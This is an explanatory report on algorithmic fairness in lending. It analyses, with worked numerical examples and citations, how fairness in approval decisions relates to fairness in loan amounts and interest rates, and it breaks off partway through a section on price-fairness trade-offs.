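# Fairness in yes-or-no decisions and fairness in the terms that come with them: does improving one improve the other?

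## The two decisions, and what "complementary" can mean

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions that rely on statistical models treat different groups of people fairly. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to predict, from past records, who will repay a loan, commit another crime, return to hospital or do well in a job. Most of the field's measures apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or bail. But a yes usually comes with terms. A bank that grants a loan also sets its amount, length and interest rate, and it can approve men and women equally often while lending the women less.

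Some researchers describe fairness in the terms as a complement to fairness in the yes-or-no decision. That could mean that an audit needs to check both, or that improving one improves the other. A regulator could work on approvals alone and expect the terms to become fairer only if improving one does improve the other.

### A lender with two things to decide

Take a lender that offers personal loans. An applicant asks for $10,000. The lender looks at her income, savings and credit history and approves or denies the application, which is the binary decision. If it approves, it settles how much she gets, how many months she has to repay and what rate she pays. Those are the terms, or the treatment decision. Some time later she has either repaid or defaulted. Five letters cover all of this:

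- S is the applicant's group, for instance her sex or race.
- X stands for her own characteristics when she applies: income, savings, employment history.
- D is the binary decision, 1 for approval and 0 for denial.
- Z stands for the terms, usually several numbers at once.
- Y is the outcome, 1 if she repays and 0 if she defaults.

In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues (2026) argue that the terms belong at the centre of fairness research. They use the same letters apart from D. In their account, the lender sets Z based on X, and perhaps S, and Z then affects Y because a bigger instalment is harder to keep paying.

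Other institutions face a similar pair of choices. Most of these examples come from Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the same paper:

- Courts: a judge grants or refuses bail, then sets the amount and conditions; at sentencing, the judge chooses prison or probation, then the length.
- Medicine: a hospital admits a patient or does not, then chooses the medication or surgery.
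- Insurance: an insurer issues or declines a policy, then sets its cost and coverage.
- Hiring: an employer offers the job or does not, then sets the salary and working hours.

D and Z are harder to separate in practice than in theory. US lenders must notify applicants of "adverse action". Under the regulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, this includes refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms the applicant requested, unless she accepts a counteroffer. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* gives the interest rate, the length and the down payment as examples of such terms. Suppose the lender responds to the request for $10,000 by offering $6,000. The application counts as refused unless she accepts, in which case she has a loan on worse terms. A lender could therefore narrow its gap in approvals by making low offers to people it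 used to turn down, which would move some of the unfairness from D to Z.

### Measuring the yes-or-no part

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and suppose for the moment that someone knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 72 | 45 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 4 | 10 |
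| All approvals | 76 | 55 |

Demographic parity requires groups to receive favourable decisions at equal rates: P(D = 1 | S = A) = P(D = 1 | S = B). This lender violates it by approving 76% of group A and 55% of group B, an approval gap of 21 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires two other rates to match across groups. The true-positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay, P(D = 1 | Y = 1). The false-positive rate is the approval rate among people who would default, P(D = 1 | Y = 0). Here the true-positive rate is 90% in both groups (72 of 80, 45 of 50) and the false-positive rate is 20% in both (4 of 20, 10 of 50), so the lender satisfies equalized odds. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that some researchers label default as the "positive" class, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative".

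The two rules conflict because the groups repay at different rates. To reach demographic parity without changing its decisions for group A, the lender would have to approve 21 more people from group B. Only five of the group B applicants it turned down would repay, so at least 16 of the new borrowers would default, and group B's false-positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 52%. Demographic parity treats all 21 approvals as benefits, but *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) objects that approval is a bad result for a borrower who then defaults.

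US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. (It isn't specific to what this report calls treatment decisions, since a lender can commit it when approving or when pricing.) Disparate impact means that a facially neutral policy disproportionately harms one group without a legitimate justification. The counts in the table can't show whether there was disparate treatment, because that depends on how the lender made its decisions. For disparate impact, analysts often start from the ratio of approval rates, here 55/76 or about 0.72. Green, a data scientist who used to work on the subject at the CFPB, reports in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending* that many lenders treat a ratio below 0.8 or 0.9 as a warning sign. Fixing a disparity can itself raise a legal problem. Enforcing equalized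 odds generally requires a different cutoff for each group, as Barocas and colleagues explain, and setting cutoffs by group uses the protected characteristic.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", so it covers the terms as well as the approval. How much it forbids is disputed. In April 2026 the regulator, the CFPB, issued a rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that ended disparate-impact liability under the Act. The rule does not affect such claims under the Fair Housing Act or employment law, which the Supreme Court has upheld. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, also keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Two organisations sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration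 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them.

### Raw and adjusted gaps in the terms

The lender approved 76 people in group A and 55 in group B. Suppose it charges 7% to borrowers with high credit scores and 12% to those with low scores, regardless of group. In group A, 57 borrowers have high scores and 19 have low ones, so the average rate is 8.25%. In group B, 22 have high scores and 33 have low ones, so the average is 10%. The raw treatment disparity is 1.75 percentage points, or 175 basis points. After adjustment for credit score, it is zero.

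Green treats the choice between adjusted and raw measures as a question of values, which seems right, though incomplete. People who favour adjusted measures hold that a credit model should not have to correct for inequality elsewhere in society. People who favour raw ones reply that past discrimination has shaped credit scores, so adjusting for them hides part of what the audit was meant to detect. The same group can even be worse off on one kind of measure and better off on the other.

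Barocas and colleagues caution against adjusting for the mechanism by which the decision-maker discriminates. This matters more for terms than for approvals. If the lender steers group B into longer loans and charges more for them, an analyst who compares rates for loans of the same length may find no gap, although the lender chose both the length and the rate. Income and savings are candidates for adjustment, but another part of Z, such as loan length, is a much more doubtful one.

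### What lending records leave out

A lender never has all the information in the table above. Its records would show that 72 of group A's 76 borrowers and 45 of group B's 55 repaid, but not whether the 24 people it turned down in group A and the 45 in group B would have. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome is visible only where the decision was favourable. An auditor can still compute the approval gap, which doesn't depend on outcomes, but cannot compute the true-positive rate, because its denominator includes rejected applicants who would have repaid.

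Lenders fill in the missing data with "reject inference", an estimate of how denied applicants would have behaved. Green points out that this inevitably introduces error, which is more worrying when the lender has denied one group more often than others. Using only approved borrowers doesn't solve the problem, because they are a heavily filtered sample.

Loan terms add to the missing data. Denied applicants have no Z, so any measure of treatment disparity compares only approved applicants. We also observe each borrower's Y under only one set of terms. Someone who repays at 7% might default at 12%, so whether a person "would repay", which equalized odds conditions on, depends partly on the loan they are offered.

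### Why the terms looked like facts about the applicant

Standard classification cannot account for that last point. As Barocas and colleagues describe it, a model guesses an outcome Y from a person's features, on the assumption that nothing done with the guess can change Y. They add that practice often violates this assumption. Fairness research has largely adopted the same set-up. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define a decision rule over two actions, release or detain. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) lists employment, pretrial release and lending as decisions that are "binary rather than continuous". Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) tried to catalogue such modelling choices in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* and observed that they often go unstated.

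The format of the datasets contributed to the habit. A typical lending file has one row per granted loan, with columns for age, income, loan amount and duration, and a last column for repayment. *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kanubala, Valera and Gupta, 2024) describes how researchers pass all the columns but the last to the model as one block of features, merging X and Z. A 48-month loan then looks like a property of the borrower, like her income. An auditor of such a model can check whether the lender approves people with 48-month loans equally often across groups, but not why one group has so many of these loans.

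Many datasets omit the terms. Majumdar and colleagues note that COMPAS, a widely used dataset on criminal defendants, lacks bail terms, and that lending datasets tend to omit interest rates. The gap will persist for US small-business loans because in May 2026 the regulator removed pricing and denial reasons from the data lenders must report, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

The older practice has some merit, because borrowers ask for a particular amount, and a recorded loan of $6,000 may reflect a request for $6,000. Loan amount is therefore hard to use as a test of the lender's fairness unless the file also records the request. There is less doubt that the lender set the interest rate.

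### Four relations between the two kinds of fairness

Fairness in D and fairness in Z could be related in at least four ways.

- They are *jointly necessary* if each covers unfairness that the other misses.
- They are *mutually reinforcing* if improving either one improves the other.
- They are *independent* if improving one leaves the other where it was.
- They are *conflicting* if improving one makes the other worse.

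Joint necessity is a claim about what an audit would overlook, while the other three are claims about the effects of a change. Joint necessity is therefore compatible with any of them, except for an extreme form of reinforcement. If fixing approvals always fixed the terms completely, nobody would need to check the terms.

When Majumdar and colleagues write that parity in treatment decisions "complements parity in binary decisions", they mean that fairness requires both. They argue in the same sentence that fair predictions alone cannot remove the unfair effects of unequal terms. They do not test how changing a lender's approval process affects its terms, and they leave methods for making both decisions together to future work. They come closest to showing that improving one kind of fairness improves the other when they recalculate men's credit-risk scores as if the men had received women's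 loan terms. The men's estimated risk falls, which could affect later approvals. But in one of the two datasets, the men already had lower risk scores, so the correction would widen the difference between the sexes.

Joint necessity is the easiest of the four to support, because it takes only one sound case in each direction. The lender in the example is one such case, at least in principle, because it charges the same rate for the same score and still has an approval gap of 21 points. For the other direction, Kanubala and colleagues cite a microfinance study by Agier and Szafarz (2013), which found no significant difference between men and women in approval rates but a substantial difference in loan amounts.

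Reinforcement is much harder to show, because someone has to change one decision and measure the other before and after, ideally against a comparison group. For example, the lender might adopt a new approval model, leave its pricing rule alone, and see whether the 175 basis points shrink. A survey showing that lenders with fair approvals also tend to have fair prices would be weaker evidence, since careful management or a strict regulator could produce both. "Mutually" also means that the effect has to run both ways. Fairer terms will probably affect approvals slowly, because they have to show up in repayment records before they can influence whom a lender approves.

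The same kind of test could support independence, but only if its estimate is precise. A small study that finds no significant change in interest rates may have missed a real one, so its result would be nearly as consistent with reinforcement or conflict.

Evidence of conflict would be two gaps that move in opposite directions after one change, or a proof that no policy can close both under a fixed constraint such as the lender's budget. Whether we find a conflict can depend on whether we use raw or adjusted figures. If the lender approves more low-score applicants from group B and keeps charging them 12%, the group's average rate goes up while the adjusted gap stays at zero.

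## What fairness in one decision implies about the other

We can show by arithmetic, without any data, that if the applicants stay the same and the lender changes nothing, fair approvals imply almost nothing about whether the terms are fair, or vice versa. There are two exceptions. A fairness condition on both decisions taken together guarantees fairness in each, and a lender that uses a single score to approve applicants and set prices can make both decisions fair by making the score fair in a strong enough sense.

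### The amount per applicant

Let Z be the loan amount, and define T = D × Z as the amount each applicant receives. Someone who gets a $10,000 loan has T = 10,000, and someone whom the lender turns down has T = 0. To find a group's average, split its applicants into approved and denied:

E[T] = P(D = 1) × E[Z | D = 1] + P(D = 0) × 0 = P(D = 1) × E[Z | D = 1]

So the average amount per applicant is the approval rate times the average loan among approved applicants. This holds within each group, and dividing one group's equation by the other's gives a relation between three ratios:

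ratio of amounts per applicant = ratio of approval rates × ratio of average loans

Two invented lenders show what can happen.

| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lender 1:** approval rate | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Average loan | $10,000 | $8,000 | 0.80 |
| Amount per applicant | $6,000 | $4,800 | 0.80 |
| **Lender 2:** approval rate | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Average loan | $8,000 | $10,000 | 1.25 |
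| Amount per applicant | $4,800 | $4,800 | 1.00 |

Lender 1 passes any audit of approval rates, but group B still gets 20% less money. Lender 2 passes an audit of the amount lent per applicant, but only because it lends more to the people it accepts in group B, which offsets turning down more of that group. The larger loans don't help the people it turned down.

Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, use T itself as a fairness measure. They simulated applicants whose requests averaged about $500,000 for men and $550,000 for women, with half of each sex qualifying for approval, and trained a model on these data. Adjusting the model's approvals for demographic parity or equalized odds widened the gap in T, which reached $25,384 per applicant under full equalized odds. Adjusting them for T directly closed the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one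 percentage point.

The adjustment could change only approvals, because the amounts were whatever people had asked for. By the equation above, a lender that approves 50% of these men can then approve only about 45% of the women. Equal funding and equal approval rates conflict here because Z is fixed and differs between the groups. The original gap is also hard to blame on the lender, since it came from the applicants' requests.

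### A guarantee that runs one way

Equal averages of T were not enough to make lender 2 fair, but equal distributions would be. Suppose that every granted loan is larger than zero, and that T has the same distribution in both groups, so that the same share of applicants gets nothing, the same share gets up to $1,000, and so on. Then both decisions satisfy parity:

1. T is zero exactly when the lender denies the application. The groups have the same share of zeros, so they have the same denial rate and the same approval rate.
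2. Take any amount t. The share of applicants with a loan of at most t is the same in both groups. Dividing it by the approval rate, which step 1 showed to be equal, gives the share of *borrowers* with a loan of at most t. That share is therefore equal too, for every t, so the approved applicants in the two groups have the same distribution of loans.

Conversely, if approval rates are equal and loans among the approved are equal, the distributions of T are equal too. But neither condition implies the other. Lender 1 could cut group B's loans from $8,000 to $80 and its approval rates would still match. A lender that gives everyone it approves exactly $10,000 could approve 60% of one group and 5% of the other. So, at least in principle, equal distributions of T require both kinds of fairness.

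The same argument applies to adjusted measures. If T has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same income and credit history, approval rates and loans also match among those people, though the raw figures may still differ.

To put a number on how far two distributions are apart, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change that would turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) applies it to the benefits that groups receive, and proves that it reduces to the demographic parity gap when the benefit is only ever 0 or 1. Lender 2 has a gap of zero in average T, but if all its loans within a group are the same size, the Wasserstein distance is $1,920 per applicant. (Turning group B's distribution into group A's means cutting $2,000 from the loans of 48% of applicants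 and giving $8,000 to another 12%.)

Medical statisticians often work with data with this structure, since many of their variables are zero for most patients and vary among the rest. According to *A Simple Chi-Square Statistic for Testing Homogeneity of Zero-Inflated Distributions*, an ideal test would compare both the proportion of zeros and the distribution of the other values. *Two-Part and Related Regression Models for Longitudinal Data* describes models with one equation for whether the value is zero and another for its size. A lending auditor could use either method for loan amounts.

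### Why interest rates need a different treatment

None of this carries over directly to interest rates, because if Z is the rate, D × Z wrongly treats a denial as a loan at 0%. A lender that approves 60% of group A at 8% and 48% of group B at 10% has an average D × Z of 4.8 for both groups, although group B does worse on both decisions. Denying more people in group B would lower its average and make the group look better off. Some lenders also offer 0% loans, which is a problem for the proof because a zero then doesn't always identify a denial.

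Keeping D and Z as a pair instead of multiplying them solves the problem. Each applicant's result is either "no loan" or "a loan at rate z", and fairness requires the joint distribution of these results to be the same in both groups. Both steps of the proof then work as before, with "no loan" in place of zero.

The joint distribution also matters when Z contains several terms. Suppose that in each group, half the loans run for 12 months and half for 48, and half charge 7% interest and half 12%. Each term passes on its own. But if group A's long loans charge 7% and group B's charge 12%, group B would pay far more interest.

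Another option is to convert everything to money. In a further experiment, Pichler and colleagues score an approved mortgage by its estimated return minus its total interest cost, and a denial as zero. Multiplication makes sense again, but it requires guessing what the loan is worth to the borrower. An expensive enough loan also scores below zero, so denying it raises the group's average.

### Equalized odds leaves out the terms

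Equalized odds compares P(D = 1 | Y = 1) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0) across groups, and Z appears in neither. The lender in the previous section could double group B's interest rates and still satisfy equalized odds, as long as the same people repaid.

But higher rates might cause some borrowers to default, and this can disturb a measure of predictive fairness even when the lender approves the same people. Group B had 50 people who would repay, of whom the lender approved 45 (90%), and 50 who would default, of whom it approved 10 (20%). If the higher rates push five of the approved repayers into default, there are now 45 who would repay, of whom the lender has approved 40 (89%), and 55 who would default, of whom it has approved 15 (27%). The lender now violates equalized odds. The violation looks like leniency towards group B's defaulters, but the higher rates caused it.

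One could extend the rule by requiring the pair (D, Z) to have the same distribution in both groups given Y, but it isn't clear what Y should then be. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, consider a bank with several types of loan and point out that a person might be able to repay some types and not others. The truth about an applicant is then a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each type of loan, and they leave open how to divide the groups on that basis.

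### Fair scores, cutoffs and prices

Many lenders use a model to score each applicant and approve those who score above a cutoff. *ABCFair* (2024) notes that fairness definitions mostly apply to the decision rather than the score, and standard software also applies them to the decision. This matters for terms because lenders often use the same score to set the price of the loan.

Take two groups of 100 applicants, and let the score be the probability that the applicant repays.

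| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half | 50 people at 0.9 | 50 people at 0.6 |
| Lower-scoring half | 50 people at 0.1 | 50 people at 0.4 |
| Approved at a cutoff of 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved at a cutoff of 0.7 | 50 | 0 |
| Approved at a cutoff of 0.3 | 50 | 100 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender satisfies demographic parity. If money gets tight and it raises the cutoff to 0.7, it approves nobody in group B. To prevent this, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, propose *strong demographic parity*, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group, so that approval rates match at every cutoff. They also prove that the Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores equals the approval gap averaged over all possible cutoffs. Both are 0.3 here, because the gap is 50 percentage points for cutoffs between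 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere.

Now suppose the lender keeps the cutoff at 0.5 and sets the interest rate, in percent, at 16 minus ten times the score. Approved applicants in group A pay 7% and those in group B pay 10%. The approval gap is zero and the raw treatment disparity is 300 basis points, although the lender never looked at anyone's group. This could not happen under strong demographic parity, which requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups. If approval and price depend only on the score, they must then have the same distribution in both groups too.

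This is the only condition on a binary classifier's output that carries over to the terms, but it depends on a strong assumption about the lender, which fails if a loan officer can adjust the rate or a second model sets the price from other information. The condition is also demanding, because when the groups differ in their chances of repaying, as they do here, the lender must move scores away from its best estimates to make the score distributions equal. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) concludes that exact fairness is nearly always unattainable when such losses are taken into account, and proposes an approximate version. In insurance, *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses the exact criterion to quantify discrimination.

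A score can also be fair by being *calibrated* within each group, which means that among people in that group with a score of 0.6, 60% repay, and likewise for every other score. The scores in the table are calibrated by construction. The natural counterpart for a yes-or-no decision is that groups have an equal *positive predictive value*, the share of approved applicants who repay. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove that applying a single cutoff to calibrated scores cannot guarantee this in general, even when both groups have the same set of possible scores.

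This is because, with calibrated scores, the positive predictive value equals the average score among the approved. In the table, that average is 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. Approved members of both groups meet the same threshold, but those in group A exceed it by more on average.

This average also determines the group's average rate, which under the pricing rule above is 16 minus ten times its positive predictive value, again giving 7% and 10%. So if a lender's prices fall in a straight line as a calibrated score rises, groups have equal average rates exactly when they have equal predictive values, at least if the rate doesn't itself change who repays. Canetti and colleagues show that separate cutoffs for each group can equalize predictive values when the groups share the same possible scores. As with equalized odds, that means using the protected characteristic to decide.

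### Parity across loan tiers

Another approach is to treat the whole decision as a choice between several outcomes. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) describe a version of demographic parity for this case, which they credit to earlier work. Under this version, every group must have the same probability of receiving each outcome. In their example, a bank offers a micro-loan, standard credit or a premium line. If 15% of one group gets the premium line, 15% of every other group must get it too.

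That example has no tier for denial, so a bank could satisfy parity across tiers among its borrowers while denying far more people in one group. If "no loan" is one of the tiers, parity across tiers covers both decisions, because the approval rate is the share left after denials. This is again parity in the joint distribution of D and Z, with Z rounded to a few levels.

| | No loan | Micro-loan | Standard | Premium |
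|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The approval gap here is zero, and so is the gap in standard loans. Only the first and last loan tiers have 20-point gaps. Grazioso and colleagues measure unfairness by the largest gap in any tier, which is 20 points.

They also tested how much information is lost when several outcomes are collapsed into two. They divided people in Adult, a census dataset on income, into three classes by income and education, and compared a model's predictions for men and women. The largest gap in any class was 32 points, but the gap was 5 points when they reduced the classes to two by comparing the low-income, low-education class with everyone else. Across all their measures and datasets, collapsing the classes hid differences of up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes exaggerated them. For demographic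 parity, some of this follows from the definitions, because the gap in one class can't exceed the largest gap in any class. The classes were also facts about people, such as their income, rather than terms that anyone had set, though the arithmetic would be the same for loan tiers.

Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict less when there are more than two outcomes, because both can then hold even if groups repay at different rates. For example, suppose people pay on time, pay late or default, and the groups differ only in how many pay on time rather than late. A lender that treats on-time and late payers identically can satisfy both rules. Grazioso and colleagues prove the general condition for satisfying both and expect it to hold very rarely in practice.

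Tiers are a rough substitute for terms that vary continuously. If the "standard" tier covers loans from $5,000 to $15,000, a lender can put both groups in that tier equally often and still give one group smaller loans. The definitions do not yet cover continuous outcomes.

### Envy and utility

Economists studied fair division long before computer scientists studied fair classification, and their definitions are not limited to two outcomes. Hossain and colleagues adapt two of these definitions, both based on utility, a number for how much a person values each possible outcome.

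- *Group equitability* requires the average utility that people get from their own outcomes to be equal across groups.
- *Group envy-freeness* requires that people in one group, on average, value their own outcomes at least as much as they would value the other group's outcomes.

The original versions apply to individuals, which makes them too strict for lending. If everyone wants a loan, the lender can prevent envy only by approving all applicants, rejecting all of them, or drawing lots with equal chances.

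If a loan has a utility of 1 and a denial has a utility of 0, both group definitions reduce to demographic parity, provided that neither group envies the other. They can also represent terms if better loans have a higher utility. But they compare averages, so they have the same weakness as the average of T. If utility is the amount of money, lender 2 satisfies both definitions.

The result changes if people value the first few thousand dollars more than the next few. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, group A's 60% chance of $8,000 is worth about 54 and group B's 48% chance of $10,000 is worth 48, so group B envies group A. Whether lender 2 is fair on this approach depends on what applicants want, which approval rates don't measure and lenders rarely record.

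Hossain and colleagues also criticise earlier envy-based definitions, in which the lender has a separate decision rule for each group and the test is whether group B would do better under group A's rule. The lender can cheat by writing a rule for group A that recognises group B's applicants from their other characteristics and turns them down. Group B would then do no better under group A's rule, even if the lender approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. The same trick would work for prices. Comparing the outcomes people received prevents this, and an auditor can do it without access to the lender's model.

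Unfairness is also harder to repair when decisions go beyond yes or no. A lender can adjust a finished yes-or-no classifier to satisfy equalized odds using only its decisions, people's groups and their actual outcomes. Hossain and colleagues prove that no similar adjustment is possible in general for their fairness definitions. Without information about people's utilities, only trivial rules are certain to be fair, such as giving everyone the same lottery over outcomes.

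### Possible combinations and actual changes

These results all concern which combinations of D and Z are possible, and some of those may still be rare. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) ask language models for both an approval and an interest tier to catch disparities that equal approvals would hide, but their tests did not show the pattern their theory predicted.

The algebra also doesn't determine how the average loan changes when a lender changes its approval rate. Suppose lender 2 raises group B's approval rate from 48% to 60%. If the average loan stays at $10,000, the amount per applicant rises from $4,800 to $6,000. If the total lent to the group stays the same, the average loan falls to $8,000. If the newly approved applicants want larger loans than the existing borrowers, the average could rise. The equation E[T] = P(D = 1) × E[Z | D = 1] holds in all three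 cases. Which one occurs depends on who the new borrowers are and whether the lender responds by changing its terms.

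## How changing one decision can move the other

A lender can shift the average terms of its loans by changing whom it approves, even if its pricing rule stays the same. Changing the terms can also affect who gets a loan, either immediately or years later. A shared risk score and feedback from repayment records can make the two kinds of fairness improve together, while limits on profit and changes in the mix of borrowers more often mean that improving one worsens the other.

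### New borrowers change the average

Suppose a lender charges 5% to low-risk borrowers and 9% to high-risk borrowers, whatever their group. It then equalizes its approval rates by accepting 30 more high-risk applicants from group B.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| Low-risk borrowers, at 5% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| High-risk borrowers, at 9% | 20 | 10 | 40 |
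| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Average interest rate | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.0% |

The approval gap falls from 30 percentage points to zero, while the raw treatment disparity rises from zero to 120 basis points. This rise comes entirely from the change in the mix of approved applicants. The pricing rule does not change, so the adjusted disparity stays at zero.

The size of the effect follows from a short formula:

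change in average rate = new borrowers' share of all borrowers × (their average rate − the old average rate)

Here that is 30/80 × (9 − 5.8), or 1.2 percentage points. Whether the average rises or falls depends on how risky the new borrowers are. If all 30 had been low-risk, group B's average would have fallen to 5.5%. If 24 had been low-risk and 6 high-risk, it would have stayed at 5.8%. A lender that ranks applicants by risk and relaxes its cutoff will mostly add people who are riskier than its existing borrowers, so the average will rise. But if prejudiced loan officers had been turning down low-risk applicants from group B, ending that practice would add those applicants and might lower the average.

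The 120 basis points are hard to see as a loss for group B, since nobody's rate went up. The equal averages at the start were arguably more misleading, because 64% of group A's applicants had a 5% loan and only 40% of group B's did. Those shares have not changed. Group B's joint distribution of approvals and rates also moves closer to group A's, as the share of group B's applicants who would need a different outcome to match it falls from 30% to 24%. So the lender has become much fairer in its approvals, somewhat fairer on the joint measure, and less fair in its raw average rates.

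Conversely, a lender under pressure over the 120 basis points could eliminate them by going back to rejecting the 30 people.

### Past terms change who repays

The composition effect is immediate. Terms usually take longer to affect approvals because they do so through repayment. Harsher terms cause some borrowers to default, which raises the lender's estimate of risk, and the lender then denies people who resemble the defaulters.

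Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 borrowers. In both groups, 10% would default at an interest rate of 7% and 20% would default at 12%. The lender has charged everyone in group A 7% and everyone in group B 12%. Most of group A lives in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. For its next round of loans, the lender builds a model that uses only people's district, not their group or the rate they paid.

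| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers from group A | 80 | 20 |
| Defaults among them | 8 | 2 |
| Past borrowers from group B | 20 | 80 |
| Defaults among them | 4 | 16 |
| Estimated risk of default | 12% | 18% |

If the lender denies anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, it denies every applicant from the south. If new applicants are spread across the districts as the old borrowers were, it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The entire gap of 60 percentage points comes from the old prices, because the estimated risk would have been 10% in both districts if everyone had paid 7%.

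Majumdar and colleagues make the general point that risk scores can stay biased even after the lender removes past terms from the inputs, since the terms have already affected the outcomes that the score predicts. In the example, leaving out the interest rate is part of the problem, because the district then acts as a stand-in for it. A model that included the rate could attribute the extra defaults to the 12% loans and predict a 10% risk for a southerner at 7%. That only helps if the lender enters 7%. If it enters the 12% that it usually charges group B, the prediction is 20% and the applicant gets a denial again. (Majumdar and colleagues propose a treatment-neutral score, which averages the predicted risk over a common set of terms.)

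The damage can also spread beyond the original lender. Majumdar and colleagues note that banks rely on scores from outside firms such as FICO and SCHUFA both to decide on loans and to justify different interest rates. If those firms' data include the extra defaults, other lenders may deny or overcharge the same people. And once a lender stops lending in the south, it collects no new repayment records there that could correct its estimate.

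Outcome feedback occurs only if the terms affect repayment strongly enough to move people across the cutoff and the lender updates its estimates from its own or others' records. The model must also have some input that separates the groups. Without the district as an input, everyone's estimated risk would be 15% and the lender would approve both groups.

The effect of fairer terms on approvals depends on which term is unfair. A lender that gives women smaller loans than they want treats them worse, but smaller instalments are easier to pay. Women's repayment records may therefore look better than men's and raise their later approval rate. Equalizing loan amounts could then lower that rate. Fairer terms are more likely to lead to fairer approvals when the unfairness is in the interest rate.

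### Equal prices can shut people out

Go back to the lender that charges 5% and 9%, after it has equalized approvals. Suppose each loan is for $1,000 over one year, the lender pays 3% for its funds, and it loses everything when a borrower defaults, which 1% of low-risk and 5% of high-risk borrowers do. Its expected profit per loan is

(1 − default rate) × $1,000 × (1 + interest rate) − $1,030

which comes to $9.50 for a low-risk borrower at 5% and $5.50 for a high-risk borrower at 9%.

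Now a regulator notices the 120-basis-point difference in rates and orders the lender to charge everyone 7%. A low-risk loan then earns $29.30 and a high-risk loan loses $13.50. If the lender is free to choose whom to approve, it will deny all high-risk applicants, leaving approval rates of 64% in group A and 40% in group B. Every borrower then pays the same rate, but approval rates differ by 24 percentage points.

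The lender could afford to keep lending to everyone, since the 120 low-risk loans would earn $3,516 and the 60 high-risk loans would lose $810. But it earns more by refusing the high-risk borrowers, and a competitor that offered 5% would take the low-risk customers whose payments cover the losses. A fixed lending budget creates a similar conflict over loan amounts, because making more loans means making smaller ones.

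This conflict arises because the difference in rates reflects a difference in cost. If the lender had been charging low-risk borrowers in group B 6% without a difference in cost to justify it, it would still make $9.50 per loan after cutting their rate to 5%, and would have no reason to deny them.

Conflict is also possible when everyone costs the same to serve. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study a seller with one product and two groups of customers who differ in how much they are willing to pay. The seller sets a price for each group, and a person buys if she values the product at least that much. Nobody gets a formal denial, so the share of a group that buys is the closest thing to an approval rate. They define four kinds of fairness:

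- *Price fairness*: both groups face the same price.
- *Demand fairness*: the same share of each group buys.
- *Surplus fairness*: the average benefit is the same, where a buyer's benefit is her valuation minus the price and a non-buyer's is zero.
- *No-purchase valuation fairness*: the people who don't buy valued the product equally on average in both groups.

They prove that no prices can satisfy all four if the groups' average valuations differ. The proof splits a group's average valuation into three parts:

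average valuation = share not buying × their average valuation + average surplus + price × share buying

If the groups match on all four kinds of fairness, every quantity on the right is the same across groups, so the average valuations must be the same too.

Even two kinds of fairness are often incompatible. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the share of a group that buys is 1 − price/maximum, so two groups with different maximums can't have the same positive price and the same share of buyers unless nobody buys. In this model, which economists call linear demand, only price fairness and no-purchase valuation fairness can coexist. When valuations follow exponential distributions with different means, no two kinds can. Price and demand fairness sometimes coexist for other combinations of distributions. Cohen and colleagues give a case in which about 20% of each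 group buys at a price of 1.594, but the match depends on the seller charging that price.

Their main numerical example shows what happens as a rule tightens. A group with low valuations, from 0 to 1, makes up 35% of customers. The other 65% have valuations from 0 to 4.5, and each unit costs 0.6. If we read the valuations and unit cost as hundreds of dollars, the model gives the following results.

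| | Low-valuation group: price | Share buying | High-valuation group: price | Share buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | $80 | 20% | $255 | 43% |
| Price gap narrowed by 21% | $91 | 9% | $229 | 49% |
| Equal prices | $255 | 0% | $255 | 43% |
| Equal shares buying | $59 | 41% | $266 | 41% |

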